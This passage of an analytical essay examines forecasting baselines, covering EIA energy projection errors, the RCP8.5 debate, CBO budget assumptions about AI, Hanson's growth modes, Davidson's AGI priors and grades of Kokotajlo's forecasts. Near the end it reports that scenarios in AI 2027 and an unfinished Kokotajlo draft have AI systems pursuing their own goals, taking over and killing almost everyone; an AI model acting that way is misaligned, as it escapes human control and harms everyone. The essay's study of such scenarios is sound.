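| Wellhead price of natural gas, after inflation | 31.4% | 24.0% |
| US petroleum consumption | 5.2% | 63.7% |
| US crude oil production | 6.2% | 62.0% |
| Net petroleum imports | 9.9% | 63.7% |

EIA's projections were off by about a third for fuel prices and by 5 to 10 percent for quantities. Consumption changes slowly because people keep their cars and furnaces for years, whereas the oil price can halve in months. A planner copying figures into a baseline for the 2040s can therefore trust the fuel consumption figures more than the prices.

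Projections of quantities can also be wrong. An EIA table of total energy use shows that the 2019 edition of its projections was within 0.1 percent for 2019 but 7.8 percent too high for 2020, when the pandemic kept people at home. The error fell to 2.8 percent for 2021. Across all editions since the 1990s, the average error for 2020 was 19 percent. Many of those editions were old, and their projections of energy use had been too high since long before the pandemic.

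The assumption of fixed laws explains part of that tendency. New laws, such as standards for appliances and cars, have usually reduced the energy the country uses per dollar of output, so projections without new laws tend to be too high. EIA also projected too little wind and solar power, partly because Congress kept extending tax credits that the analysts had to assume would expire. A forecaster can correct for this by checking how earlier Reference cases turned out, which would be a genuine outside view. The uncorrected projection is still the right baseline for estimating what another extension would do.

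Other errors had nothing to do with the law. Drilling companies learned to extract oil and gas from shale much more cheaply, and from the early 2010s American oil production grew faster than EIA had projected. In some years gas production exceeded even the side case that assumed plentiful supply. An outside view would not have helped. A forecaster who studied EIA's record in 2011 would have found that 62 percent of its oil production projections had been too high, and would have adjusted the next one downward just before production rose sharply. Past errors are a better guide when their cause persists, as when a legislature keeps renewing tax credits.

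Forecasts of solar power contained both kinds of error. EIA attributes the faster growth of wind and solar to rapidly falling costs as well as to the renewed credits and state requirements. The International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, made a similar error in its global projections. In edition after edition during the 2010s, its main scenario projected roughly level yearly additions of solar power, while actual additions kept growing. That scenario included policies that governments had announced but not yet carried out, so the assumption of frozen laws explains less of its error than of EIA's. The agency's analysts mainly failed to extend a trend in cost and manufacturing that was already visible.

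This matters even to someone who uses the baseline only for comparison. Suppose analysts are estimating the cost of a subsidy of $25 per megawatt-hour of solar power. Their baseline has companies producing 100 million megawatt-hours a year without the subsidy, and they expect the subsidy to add 50 million, so they estimate that it will cost $3.75 billion a year. If solar power turns out cheap enough for companies to produce 300 million without help, and the subsidy still adds 50 million, the government pays for 350 million, or $8.75 billion. The analysts were right about the added power, but their cost estimate was $5 billion a year too low.

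Electricity prices stayed close to EIA's projections or slightly below them. Cheaper gas and renewables lowered costs, while spending on equipment and compliance raised them. This supports the critics who argued, against the tenfold fall in energy prices that Kokotajlo describes, that cheap solar panels would not make the whole electricity bill cheap.

### RCP8.5 and "business as usual"

Climate researchers need longer horizons, usually to 2100, because carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for so long. In a no-new-policy scenario, they assume a course for population, economic growth and technology, add no further climate policy, and calculate the resulting emissions. They then use climate models to estimate the warming those emissions would cause. To measure what a strict policy achieves, they compare this scenario with one that includes the policy. The IPCC's warning that such baselines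 are counterfactual is especially relevant here because governments have been adopting climate policies for decades.

The best-known high-emissions scenario is RCP8.5. RCP stands for Representative Concentration Pathway, and 8.5 is the extra heating in 2100, in watts per square metre of the earth's surface. Its developers intended it as a high-emissions scenario, but scientists and journalists widely called it "business as usual" (Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium, 2021). Many readers took that phrase to mean the future we should expect if nothing special happens.

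In *Emissions*, a commentary in *Nature*, Hausfather and Peters (2020) urged people to stop treating the worst case as the most likely outcome, and argued that "more-realistic baselines make for better policy". One reason to doubt the worst case, RCP8.5, was that it requires a very large increase in coal use over the century. In the United States, at least, coal use had instead fallen, and faster than in EIA's Reference case and most of its side cases. The climate scientist Mann (2020), who criticized the commentary in *The STORY about the ‘business as usual’ story is misleading*, wrote that it put warming under business as usual at about 3°C, rather than the usual range of 3 to 5°C.

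Mann thought the commentary itself misleading. Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy had argued that RCP8.5 closely matched total carbon dioxide emissions up to the present, and they called the scenario "neither problematic nor misleading" in the title of their 2020 reply to Hausfather and Peters. But pathways that will be far apart in 2100 differ little in their first decades. In the newer set of scenarios that replaced the RCPs, two middle pathways fit near-term cumulative emissions much better than the successor to RCP8.5. A good match up to 2020 is therefore weak support for using RCP8.5 to describe 2100.

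The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, was content to drop the term "business as usual" but did not think that doing so would change much of substance. That is reasonable for research on how the climate responds to heavy emissions, since the physics is the same whatever the scenario is called. An engineer testing whether a sea wall would survive a bad outcome can also use a high-emissions pathway without believing it is likely. The label matters more for policy. A programme that would hold warming to 2°C prevents three degrees of warming against a 5°C baseline but one degree against a 3°C baseline. Someone deciding how much to pay for it wants to know how much warming it would prevent in the world that would otherwise come about, so the baseline has to be reasonably likely.

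### What half a point of growth does to a policy's cost

We can calculate how much an error in the baseline matters for the fund for displaced workers. CBO's figures for debt, in dollars and as a share of GDP, imply an economy of $31.9 trillion in 2026 and $46.7 trillion in 2036, which is growth of about 3.9 percent a year including inflation. In a second baseline with the same inflation but half a point more real growth, the economy grows about 4.4 percent a year and is about 5 percent larger in 2036 than CBO's figures imply.

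Suppose first that Congress pays 1 percent of GDP into the fund each year from 2027 to 2036. The total is 1 percent of $31.9 trillion multiplied by the sum of ten growth factors:

0.319 × (1.039 + 1.039² + … + 1.039^10) = $3.96 trillion.

Using 1.044 rather than 1.039 makes the fund's cost $4.07 trillion, a difference of about $110 billion, or 3 percent. If Congress instead paid in a flat $100 billion a year, the cost would be $1 trillion under both baselines. An official comparing two versions of the fund could use either baseline.

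Congress might want to set up the fund and also return debt in 2036 to its 2026 share of GDP, 100.6 percent. Under CBO's baseline, debt before any payment into the fund would be $56.2 trillion and would have to be $9.2 trillion lower. In the larger economy, the same debt would have to be only $6.8 trillion lower. Faster growth also raises revenue. *美国生产率增长非AI驱动，财政决策或存万亿级债务风险* (虎嗅网, 2026), a Chinese summary of an analysis by Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that each tenth of a percentage point of productivity growth changes deficits over ten years by about $300 billion. An extra half point would therefore lower deficits by about $1.5 trillion and leave debt about $5.3 trillion above the target.

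Changing the growth rate by half a percentage point changes the cost of the fund by 3 percent and the size of the debt problem by more than 40 percent. CBO's baseline is good enough for estimating the cost of most programmes even if its growth rate is wrong, but it is a much weaker basis for deciding whether the country can afford them.

### AI in the newest budget projections

CBO's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential Effects on the Economy and the Federal Budget*, published in December 2024, described how AI might affect the budget and called the direction, size and timing of the effects uncertain. The February 2026 baseline was the first to contain an explicit assumption about AI. It assumes that AI will add 0.1 percentage point a year to the growth of total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) in the business sector over the coming decade. *Trump’s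 immigration curbs will help take 2.4 million people out of the workforce* (Bove, 2026) reports that, under this assumption, output will be 1 percent higher in 2036 than it would have been without AI. An addition of half a point a year, five times what CBO assumes, would be well within the range of what economists think AI might do. AI also affects the projections through investment, since spending on data centres and computers accounts for much of the growth in business investment that CBO expects in 2026.

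The evidence up to mid-2026 does not contradict CBO's small allowance for AI. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve, found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on aggregate productivity appeared small so far, and that the recent pickup probably had earlier causes. Luck goes further and attributes the rise in labour productivity growth, from 1.3 percent a year in 2013–2019 to 2.4 percent a year since 2022, to firms shedding workers they had held on to during the pandemic. None of the six measures of AI use that he tested across industries explained the rise. He warns that the government might have to borrow up to $2.2 trillion more if the effect disappears. At $300 billion for each tenth of a point, though, CBO's allowance for AI accounts for only about $300 billion of that, so most of the risk lies in the rest of the productivity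 forecast.

Past productivity is a poor guide to systems that firms have barely begun to use, and Elmendorf, a former CBO director, thinks the agency's number is too low. He told Columbia Gorge News that he would put in "a bigger boost" but didn't think anybody could know the right figure. President Trump's economists are far more optimistic about growth as a whole. The White House's *The Year in Review and the Years Ahead* (2026) projects growth of 3.0 percent a year after inflation over the budget window, compared with CBO's 1.8 percent. Over ten years, the economy would grow by 34 percent at the first rate and 20 percent at the second. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Can AI avert the impending federal budget crisis?* (2026) ties much of the optimism to AI. If the White House and Congress each measure from their own figure, they lose the common standard of comparison that a baseline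 is supposed to provide.

CBO's baseline already includes a 0.1 point effect from AI, so a planner who adds AI to it could count that effect twice. Dynan and colleagues avoid this by defining their scenarios as effects beyond the 0.1 point. In the mildest scenario, annual productivity growth in the business sector is half a percentage point higher for thirty years, and everyone's income rises in proportion. GDP is about 5 percent higher after ten years and 16 percent higher after thirty. Federal debt in 2056 is 39 percentage points of GDP lower than the 175 percent in CBO's extended baseline.

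Most of that improvement comes from the rules of the baseline. Of the 39 points, 30 arise because spending does not rise in step with the larger economy. Pensions already in payment rise with prices rather than wages, and CBO's method lets budgets for defence and schools shrink relative to GDP. Higher revenue contributes 2 points, and the remaining 7 come from the combined effect of higher GDP and interest rates on existing debt. If Congress kept spending in line with the economy, as it mostly has in the past, much of the gain would disappear. Dynan and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement may be "at least partly illusory".

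CBO has not published a figure for AI's effect after 2036, although its extended projections run to 2056. Its baseline also shows no large rise in job losses. Unemployment peaks at 4.6 percent in 2026 and settles at 4.2 percent in 2032, and the share of adults in the labour force falls from 62.5 to 61.9 percent by 2036 because the population is ageing. In the most disruptive scenario of Dynan and colleagues, AI gradually raises unemployment by 2 percentage points and lowers participation by 4. They do not give this scenario a probability, but an official designing a fund for displaced workers could still use the difference between this scenario and the baseline to estimate how many people might claim.

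Other effects of AI would change even the parts of the baseline that look most settled. A Brookings working paper, *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, includes lower mortality and higher defence spending among the ways AI could affect the budget. Lower mortality would make the projected number of pensioners in the 2040s wrong, as would successful treatments against ageing.

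## The case for a reference class drawn from longer history

CBO's budget baseline, EIA's Reference case and Kokotajlo's list for 2040 all extend recent decades' trends. Critics who prefer a longer history object that this is only extrapolation, like the textbook team's estimate based on its own early chapters. To take an outside view in the narrow sense, an analyst would collect many past trends that once seemed equally reliable and count how many broke within ten or twenty years.

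A short record may contain no breaks in the trend. One participant in *What will 2040 probably look like assuming no singularity?*, the discussion of Kokotajlo's list, looked back twenty years, was amazed at how little had changed, and could name only one real change, the arrival of the internet in the 1990s. Anyone who relies on a sample like that will expect the next twenty years to be calm too. A ten-thousand-year record includes at least two periods, the spread of farming and the industrial revolution, after which the economy grew at a completely different pace.

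### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson tried to measure those changes in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), which fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years. Three "growth modes", each with its own steady doubling time, described the estimates well. In one of his fits, output doubled about every 224,000 years while people lived by foraging, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. Output therefore grew about 250 times as fast under farming as under foraging, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. If another mode sped growth up by a similar factor, output would double every nine to sixteen days. Hanson wrote that the data "weakly" suggest such a mode might appear within a century.

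Hanson (1998), in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, based his timing of the next growth mode on how much output grew during each earlier one. Output grew by a factor of a few hundred, or about eight doublings, before a new mode took over. He put the current doubling time at 15 years, and at that rate eight doublings take 120 years. He thought the current mode had already lasted about a century, so he suggested that a change could come within the next 50 years or so, with a new doubling time of between one month and four years. If output doubled every four years, the economy would grow by 19 percent a year. If it doubled every month, the economy would be about four thousand times as large after a year.

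These dates are fragile. Four days earlier, *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson 1998) had used a model of the supply and demand for investment to estimate that the switch to fast growth was about a century and a half away. The official planning a fund for the 2040s would have to take the nearer date seriously but could ignore the later one.

The 6.3-year doubling time also fits the present badly, since it implies growth of almost 12 percent a year and the world economy has grown at about 3.4 percent in recent decades. In the model, industry has not yet fully taken over from farming, so growth should still be rising towards the industrial rate. But *Hyperbolic growth*, an essay on the same history, lists successive doublings of world output that took 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years. The next doubling, which ended in 1995, took 20 years, and the one after that is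 taking longer.

Those figures can also be read as a single hyperbolic curve rather than separate modes, with growth speeding up continuously as the economy gets larger. If the first doubling took 40 years and each later one took half as long as the one before, output would become infinite after 80 years. No real economy can do that, and doublings have become longer since 1975. Open Philanthropy points out in its account of long-run growth that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation such as the European Enlightenment, but concludes that nobody can be sure whether the current one will.

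We can't tell from the early data which of the two readings is right. Nobody recorded world output in the Stone Age, so the economist Brad DeLong extended the modern series backwards using population estimates, which Hanson then revised for prehistory. A commenter on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, a long review of premodern growth, had modelled this history in a paper but still thought the data were so bad that elaborate mathematics might add little to verbal debate. The commenter also pointed out that any curve will fit if the modeller calls every departure from it an error.

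Even with perfect data, three growth modes provide only two transitions. These show that growth can change pace by a factor of a hundred, which nobody would infer from the last fifty years alone, but two cases are far too few to predict when it will happen again.

### Counting years of failure

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used a different kind of history in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021). He imagines someone who goes into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field at Dartmouth College. Each year this person learns how many researchers are working on AI, how much computing they use, and that nobody has yet built AGI, but nothing about how the systems perform. Davidson defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He asks what probability this person should give to AGI arriving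 by a given date.

His starting point is a rule that the mathematician Laplace devised for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Treat each year as a trial with the same unknown probability of success, and assume at the outset that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After *n* failures and no successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(*n* + 2), so the chance that it fails is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The chance that the next *m* trials all fail is

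(*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) × (*n* + 2)/(*n* + 3) × … × (*n* + *m*)/(*n* + *m* + 1) = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1),

because each numerator cancels the denominator before it. The chance of success within *m* years is therefore

*m*/(*n* + *m* + 1).

There are 70 years from 1956 to 2026, and another 14 to 2040. If nobody has built AGI so far, Laplace's rule of succession, with each year counted as one trial, gives a probability of 14/85, or about 16 percent, that someone will build it by 2040.

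Davidson thinks this is too high, because the rule starts from an absurd position. Before the first trial it gives a 50 percent chance of success, so in 1956 it would have predicted AGI within one year with probability 50 percent and within ten years with probability 91 percent. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed that fast. He therefore replaces one half with a lower first-trial probability, 1/*N*. In his preferred version of the model, the chance of success within *m* years becomes

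*m*/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1),

which is Laplace's rule again when *N* is 2. The table applies the formula to the 14 years from 2026 to 2040, counting failures either from 1956 or from 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a human brain's became affordable.

| First-trial probability | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 16.5% | 34.1% |
| 1/50 | 10.5% | 15.7% |
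| 1/100 | 7.7% | 10.1% |
| 1/300 | 3.7% | 4.1% |
| 1/1000 | 1.3% | 1.3% |

The first-trial probability matters most, and Davidson takes it from reference classes. He lists eleven ambitious technologies and scientific advances that researchers set out to achieve, with a median completion time of 75 years. Because the list leaves out failures, he lowers the odds and conservatively estimates 1/300, which amounts to a 25 percent chance of success within a century. He counts only two technologies in all of history that transformed work and society, which suggests a first-trial probability below 1/130. Well-known mathematical conjectures give about 1/170. They have the best data of his reference classes, but he considers them the least relevant because proving a theorem may have little in common with building AGI. He settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central figure, and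 calls all the arguments for it fairly weak.

The start date has less effect once the first-trial probability is low. One could argue that people have been trying to automate their work since about 5000 BC. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, seven thousand years of failure would reduce the chance of AGI by 2040 to 0.2 percent. But technology advanced very slowly for most of that time, so Davidson gives ancient years less weight. If he weights them by the pace of technological progress, the years before 1956 count as 139 modern ones, and the estimate rises to 2.7 percent.

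A trial can be a month instead of a year, but this only moves Laplace's answer for 2040 from 16.5 to 16.7 percent. Counting effort instead of time makes a much bigger difference. Davidson tries defining a trial as a 1 percent increase in the total years of work that AI researchers have done. He assumes that this total grows by about 11 percent a year, compared with 4.3 percent for American research in general, so AI gets about ten trials a year and a typical field gets four. This raises his central estimate for AGI by 2036 from 4 to 8 percent. If a trial is instead a 1 percent increase in the most computing anyone has used to develop a single system, the estimate rises to 15 percent.

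Averaging over these versions, and allowing a 10 percent chance that AGI is impossible, Davidson gave about 8 percent for AGI by 2036. Other choices he found plausible gave between 1 and 18 percent. That range is wide for a method meant to discipline judgment, but the method yields a useful result about scepticism. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, seventy years of failure lower the chance of success in the next year only from 1/300 to 1/370. A person who thinks AGI very unlikely by 2040 can't base that view on the long record of failure alone, and must have thought AGI extremely hard from the beginning.

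Davidson also deliberately leaves a lot out of the model, including evidence about how close existing systems are to AGI, which he concedes is the most important evidence for some people. His figure is a starting point, and someone who has seen the systems of 2026 should adjust it.

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how often trends break. Output per person in the United States has risen steadily for about 150 years. If each year is a trial at breaking the trend, Laplace's rule gives a chance of 14/165, or 8 percent, that it breaks within the next 14 years. For a trend only 20 years old, the chance is 14/35, or 40 percent. Both figures are probably too high. Davidson gives the example of a building that has stood for one month. Nobody expects it to come down after another month, because most buildings last far longer. A planner with no better data could still use the rule to rank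 trends, and rely more on the old ones than on those that began with the latest boom.

### Electricity as the precedent

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw a much calmer lesson from history, comparing AI to electricity, computing and the internet. They use "normal" for technologies that may change almost everything but do so gradually, through people and organisations that decide how to use them. They expect AI to take decades to spread through areas where mistakes can do serious harm, because institutions and regulators limit how fast it can be adopted.

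They separate stages that AI forecasts often treat as one. In slides based on the essay, Narayanan distinguishes invention, such as a large language model, from innovation, such as a code editor built on one, and from diffusion, when people take up the products and adapt to them. Each stage moves at its own pace. A model's high test scores show progress in invention, but not whether a useful product exists or how soon hospitals will buy it.

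Factories gained little productivity from electric power for nearly forty years after the first central power stations opened. Replacing a steam engine with an electric motor saved some fuel, but the large gains came when owners redesigned their buildings and production lines around small motors, which required new plant and differently trained workers. A similar delay for AI would push most of its effect on productivity beyond 2060, even if the technology were ready in 2026.

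The choice of precedent affects policy. According to a course page at Aalborg University, Denmark can mostly adapt its existing regulations if AI is normal, but may need entirely new institutions if it isn't. For the American official, the choice affects when the fund needs its money. If jobs disappear over forty years, many workers will retire before they need help and contributions can rise along with claims, but if the same jobs disappear in five years, the fund needs its money before the claims begin.

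*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, and argues that superintelligent AI could bring much larger changes. People's reasons for liking the essay don't tell us whether it is right. The stronger objection is that AI could remove one cause of the delay. Electric motors could not redesign a factory, so owners had to wait for engineers and managers to learn how. If AI systems can do most of the redesigning themselves, that reason for the forty-year delay disappears, but others remain, such as the time it takes to construct buildings or change laws.

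AI's small effect on aggregate productivity so far is only weak evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI will diffuse slowly, because a much faster transition would also have had little effect on national statistics in its first few years.

### Two histories, opposite answers

Suppose the official asks whether the economy of the 2040s will still grow at roughly its present pace. Hanson's history suggests that a change a hundred times larger than anything in living memory could be due within the century. Electricity and computing, though very important, left growth in rich countries within its familiar range. AI plausibly belongs in both histories, because it is a new general-purpose technology and might also replace human thought as an input to the economy, much as farming replaced foraging as a source of food.

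Any case belongs to many classes at once, the frequency of an outcome differs between them, and the frequencies do not show which class to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. It was only a nuisance for the publisher predicting a book's sales, but it matters more for AI, where the choice of class determines whether the planner should expect continuity or upheaval.

Some of the disagreement arises because the sources answer different questions. Davidson estimates when someone will build AGI, and Narayanan and Kapoor estimate how long a technology takes to spread once it exists, so both could be right. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2040 is 3.7 percent. If AGI then needs five years to affect the economy, it has to be built by 2035 to have an effect by 2040, and the chance of that is 2.4 percent. If it needs twenty years, even AGI built in 2026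 would have little effect until 2046. But slow diffusion can't be reconciled with Hanson's next mode this way, because an economy can't double every two weeks if its institutions take decades to adapt.

Even with the same history, the estimate depends on how we count. In Hanson's data, growth changed mode twice in two million years. If we count by years, the chance of another change in any 14-year period is about 1 in 70,000. If we count by doublings of the economy, a change comes about once every eight doublings. At 3.4 percent annual growth, the world economy goes through about two-thirds of a doubling in 14 years, so the chance is about 8 percent. Counting by doublings seems better, because much more happens in a modern decade than in a prehistoric one. But that is a judgment about what causes growth to change, and the two transitions can't confirm it.

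The calmer history is also a small sample. If electricity, computing and the internet are three trials in which a general-purpose technology could have broken the growth trend, and none did, Laplace's rule gives a 1/5 chance that the next one will. Davidson shows that this rule tends to overestimate the chance of unprecedented events. Even so, three cases can't justify near-certainty that the trend will hold.

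People usually choose between these classes by asking whether AI will remain a tool that people must learn to use, or whether it can do the learning and reorganising for them. The question is sensible, but answering it requires reasoning about the details of AI, which is the inside view they were trying to avoid. Davidson's practice of using several classes and showing how far apart they are is more honest than picking one, but someone still has to judge how much weight each class deserves.

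### What people mean by "outside view"

With several histories to choose from, and several ways of reading each, forecasters can easily present almost any opinion as the outside view. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, complained that this had happened among people who forecast AI. He listed methods he had heard them call the outside view, including reference classes, extending a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to experts or markets, correcting for a suspected bias by intuition, and doubting a claim because it sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about 20 percent of uses involved a reference class.

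Kokotajlo objected that the evidence for outside views comes mostly from work on reference classes, but makes other methods called "outside views" seem more credible too. When someone says "on the outside view, AGI is unlikely", the listener can't tell whether they have a set of comparable cases or just find the idea weird. He recommended dropping the term and naming the actual method. He would also reserve "reference class" for a fairly large sample of cases that closely resemble the one in question, and call anything weaker an analogy.

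By that standard, Hanson's growth modes and the comparison with electricity are both analogies. One reviewer of Kokotajlo's essay agreed about Hanson, and thought that calling his model an outside view overstated the strength of the reasoning. The same reviewer still used the term broadly, for arguments from patterns rather than mechanisms, without implying that either kind is better. Another reviewer objected that we don't give up words such as "truth" and "capitalism" just because people misuse them, and proposed asking speakers what they mean. Kokotajlo called this milder proposal "very sensible" but stood by his own. His stricter rule seems safer in planning for AI, because the methods on his list lead to such different conclusions.

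Trend extrapolation appears on both of his lists. Extending a trend counts as an outside view in the loose sense, but once the forecaster argues for extending one trend rather than another, people tend to call it an inside view. Every serious baseline contains arguments of that kind. For example, CBO and Medicare's trustees chose different periods of health spending to extend.

A defender of baselines can accept all this and still argue that extrapolation restrains overconfident stories. A scenario in which the world economy is ten times its 2026 size by 2040 requires growth of 18 percent a year, against 3.4 percent in the baseline. Its author has to explain what causes the difference, when it begins, and why factories, power stations and governments can keep up. A story that seemed natural when told one event at a time may turn out to need five unlikely steps. The check also applies to cautious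 stories, since an author who assumes that developers will stop building larger computers has to explain why that trend ends.

This is a good reply, but it gives the baseline less authority than planners sometimes claim for it. The comparison shows how much explanation a scenario needs, but not how probable the scenario is. If a scenario includes convincing reasons for a break in the trend, its distance from the baseline should not count against it a second time. To estimate how often breaks of that size occur, the planner needs records of other trends.

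Whether the official can call her baseline an outside view therefore depends on what she means by the term. In the narrow sense, the term covers only the parts she has corrected for the errors of earlier baselines. In the looser sense of reasoning from patterns, it covers the whole baseline, but the label doesn't make the baseline more accurate. If she left out transformative AI because it sounded far-fetched, she has no reference class for that decision and should describe it as an assumption.

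## The case for writing the future year by year

A planner can leave transformative AI out of a baseline with a single assumption. If she writes the future year by year, she has to decide how capable AI systems are in 2027, what companies do with them, and what that makes possible in 2028. If progress stops in her scenario, she also has to decide when and why.

Kokotajlo worked this way in *What 2026 looks like*, which he posted in August 2021. He wrote a history of 2022, took it as given, wrote a history of 2023 that could follow from it, and continued to 2026. For each year he used the most plausible continuation he could find, though sometimes none seemed very plausible.

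Kokotajlo complained that most authors write stories backwards, which gives them more freedom to choose the outcome. Someone who has decided that AI will cause mass unemployment by 2040 can always invent events that lead there, and her readers can't tell how many other paths she passed over. An author who works forwards has less control over where the story ends. Kokotajlo also thought that people discussed AI too abstractly, in terms such as "fast" and "slow takeoff" (how quickly AI goes from roughly human abilities to far greater ones). He quoted the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who wanted someone to write down world GDP for every year until AI began improving itself rapidly. Shlegeris said he couldn't write a consistent version unless the change was ridiculously fast.

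Kokotajlo drew up his list for 2040 in the same year as his story. The list gave planners a background they could expect even without AGI, whereas he wrote the story to find out where AI itself was heading. In a later note he recalled that his median date for powerful AI had been about 2029, and that AI systems took over in his unfinished draft for 2027. He found the takeover hard to write about, so he published the story only as far as 2026. By his own estimate, the list's assumption of no AGI was more likely to be false than true, though the list and the story did not contradict each other.

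He also suspected that many readers who thought AGI was more than twenty years away had found the story reasonable. In the story's 2026, AI systems already have weak versions of most of the abilities needed to speed up AI research, so anyone who accepted that year should have expected drastic changes soon afterwards. A reader of the list for 2040 would not have faced this conflict, because the list doesn't put events in order.

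### How the 2021 story fared

More than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Kokotajlo wrote a scenario in which companies turn language models into chatbots in 2022 and, in 2023, earn enough from them to recover their training costs within about a year. In the scenario's 2025, developers care more about letting models work longer than about making them bigger, and they use "bureaucracies" of models that pass work to one another. Developers now call such systems agents. In the scenario's 2026, AI assistants finally become useful for serious work.

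Reviewing the story in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo "got it all right" and then listed exceptions. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, whereas Kokotajlo had put the chip battle in 2024. AI first beat people at the board game Diplomacy in late 2022, not in 2025 as he had predicted. The rise in AI-generated propaganda that he expected did not come. Alexander was not a neutral judge, because he was helping Kokotajlo with a sequel at the time, and he could not yet check the last part of the story.

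*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) was more systematic. It picked out 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 and graded each one.

| Year | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| All | 19 | 9 | 7 | 54% |

(The post gives the middle columns' totals as 8 and 6, but a reader pointed out that these were added incorrectly.) The predictions were less accurate for later years. Technical claims were more accurate than claims about society, and Kokotajlo underestimated what AI systems would be able to do.

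The grades are rough because the grader spent about an hour on them, relied mostly on intuition, and counted vague statements such as "the hype is building". Judges also disagree. The grader put Kokotajlo's claim that nobody would train substantially bigger models in 2024 among the most impressive successes. But in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, an interview with Kokotajlo about his story, Collier (2026) pointed out that companies did train some bigger models that year.

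Both judges agreed that Kokotajlo was wrong about chip factories. He predicted that the chip shortage would ease in 2024 because the industry would have built many new plants. Seven opened between 2022 and 2024, but only three seemed able to make chips useful for AI, none could make the most advanced ones, and the shortage got worse. Other errors were underestimates. Kokotajlo predicted that hundreds of millions of people would talk regularly to chatbots in 2026, but he told Collier that the number was already in the billions. His list had put a billion daily users in 2040.

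His mistakes about Diplomacy and propaganda had very different consequences for the rest of the story. In the story, developers create the assistants of 2026 by training language models on Diplomacy and other games. In reality, a Diplomacy program arrived three years earlier than he had predicted and had little influence on what followed. Developers built agents by training models on mathematics, coding and web research, and the assistants still arrived at about the time he expected.

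The error about propaganda grew as the story went on. In the 2024 section, governments and campaigns use AI to push opinions. By 2026 the internet has split into four territories, each with its own censorship and propaganda, and a religious coalition runs its own email client and social network. Kokotajlo told Collier that in 2021 many technology companies seemed to be moderating content from the left, and he had expected this to continue and provoke a backlash. Instead, many companies stopped, and some changed sides. He still thinks hidden persuasion might be more common than anyone can see, but he concedes that he was probably wrong.

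It is hard to say how impressive the whole record is, because nobody has an equally detailed forecast from 2021 to compare it with. Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations have the same problem. Kokotajlo anticipated this and challenged future critics to produce a forecast of their own from that year. People are also more likely to reread old forecasts that turned out well, so one successful story is weak evidence about the method in general.

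### AI 2027 and the pace of events

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published the sequel, *AI 2027*. In this story, AI systems become good enough at coding to speed up AI research, and during 2027 they go from automating coding to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task. In one ending, American and Chinese developers keep racing, and AI systems with goals of their own kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the leading company slows down for a few months and makes its systems safe.

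AI 2027 draws on trend extrapolation, wargames, expert comments and Kokotajlo's time at OpenAI. Its authors wrote the period up to mid-2025 first, then continued one period at a time until they reached the ending. They then discarded the draft and repeated the process.

Writing forwards let the team avoid choosing an ending in advance, but the dates in the finished story were hard to change. Eli Lifland, a co-author, told Filan (2026), in *50*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, that they could easily adjust figures for computing power, but that moving the main events to 2028 or 2029 would have required extensive rewriting. Kokotajlo's median date moved to 2028 before publication, but the team kept 2027, which he still thought was the most likely single year. Alexander described the result as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning he saw about a one-in-five chance of faster progress.

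The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded to write the sequel, grades it by "pace". If events predicted for four months after publication take five months to happen, the pace is 4/5, or 0.8. In autumn 2025, an outside reviewer judged in *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) that progress was about a month behind the story. A reader replied that the story was then only a few months old, so a month's delay meant that events were moving 20 to 25 percent more slowly than predicted.

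AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) estimated that overall progress on the quantitative predictions was about 65 percent as fast as predicted, though the pace varied a lot between individual predictions.

| Quantity | In *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
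| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | by October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start over rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The coding score had started at 72 percent, so it rose by 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13. Revenue was slightly higher than in the story, and most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

The graders got 65 percent by averaging over categories. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75 percent, but seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, and the graders did not want that subject to dominate. The result also depends on the reference line. One measure of progress is the longest coding task, in human working time, that AI systems can complete at least 80 percent of the time. Progress on this measure ran at 1.04 times the pace of a central path in the forecasters' model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve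 they originally published, which contained an error.

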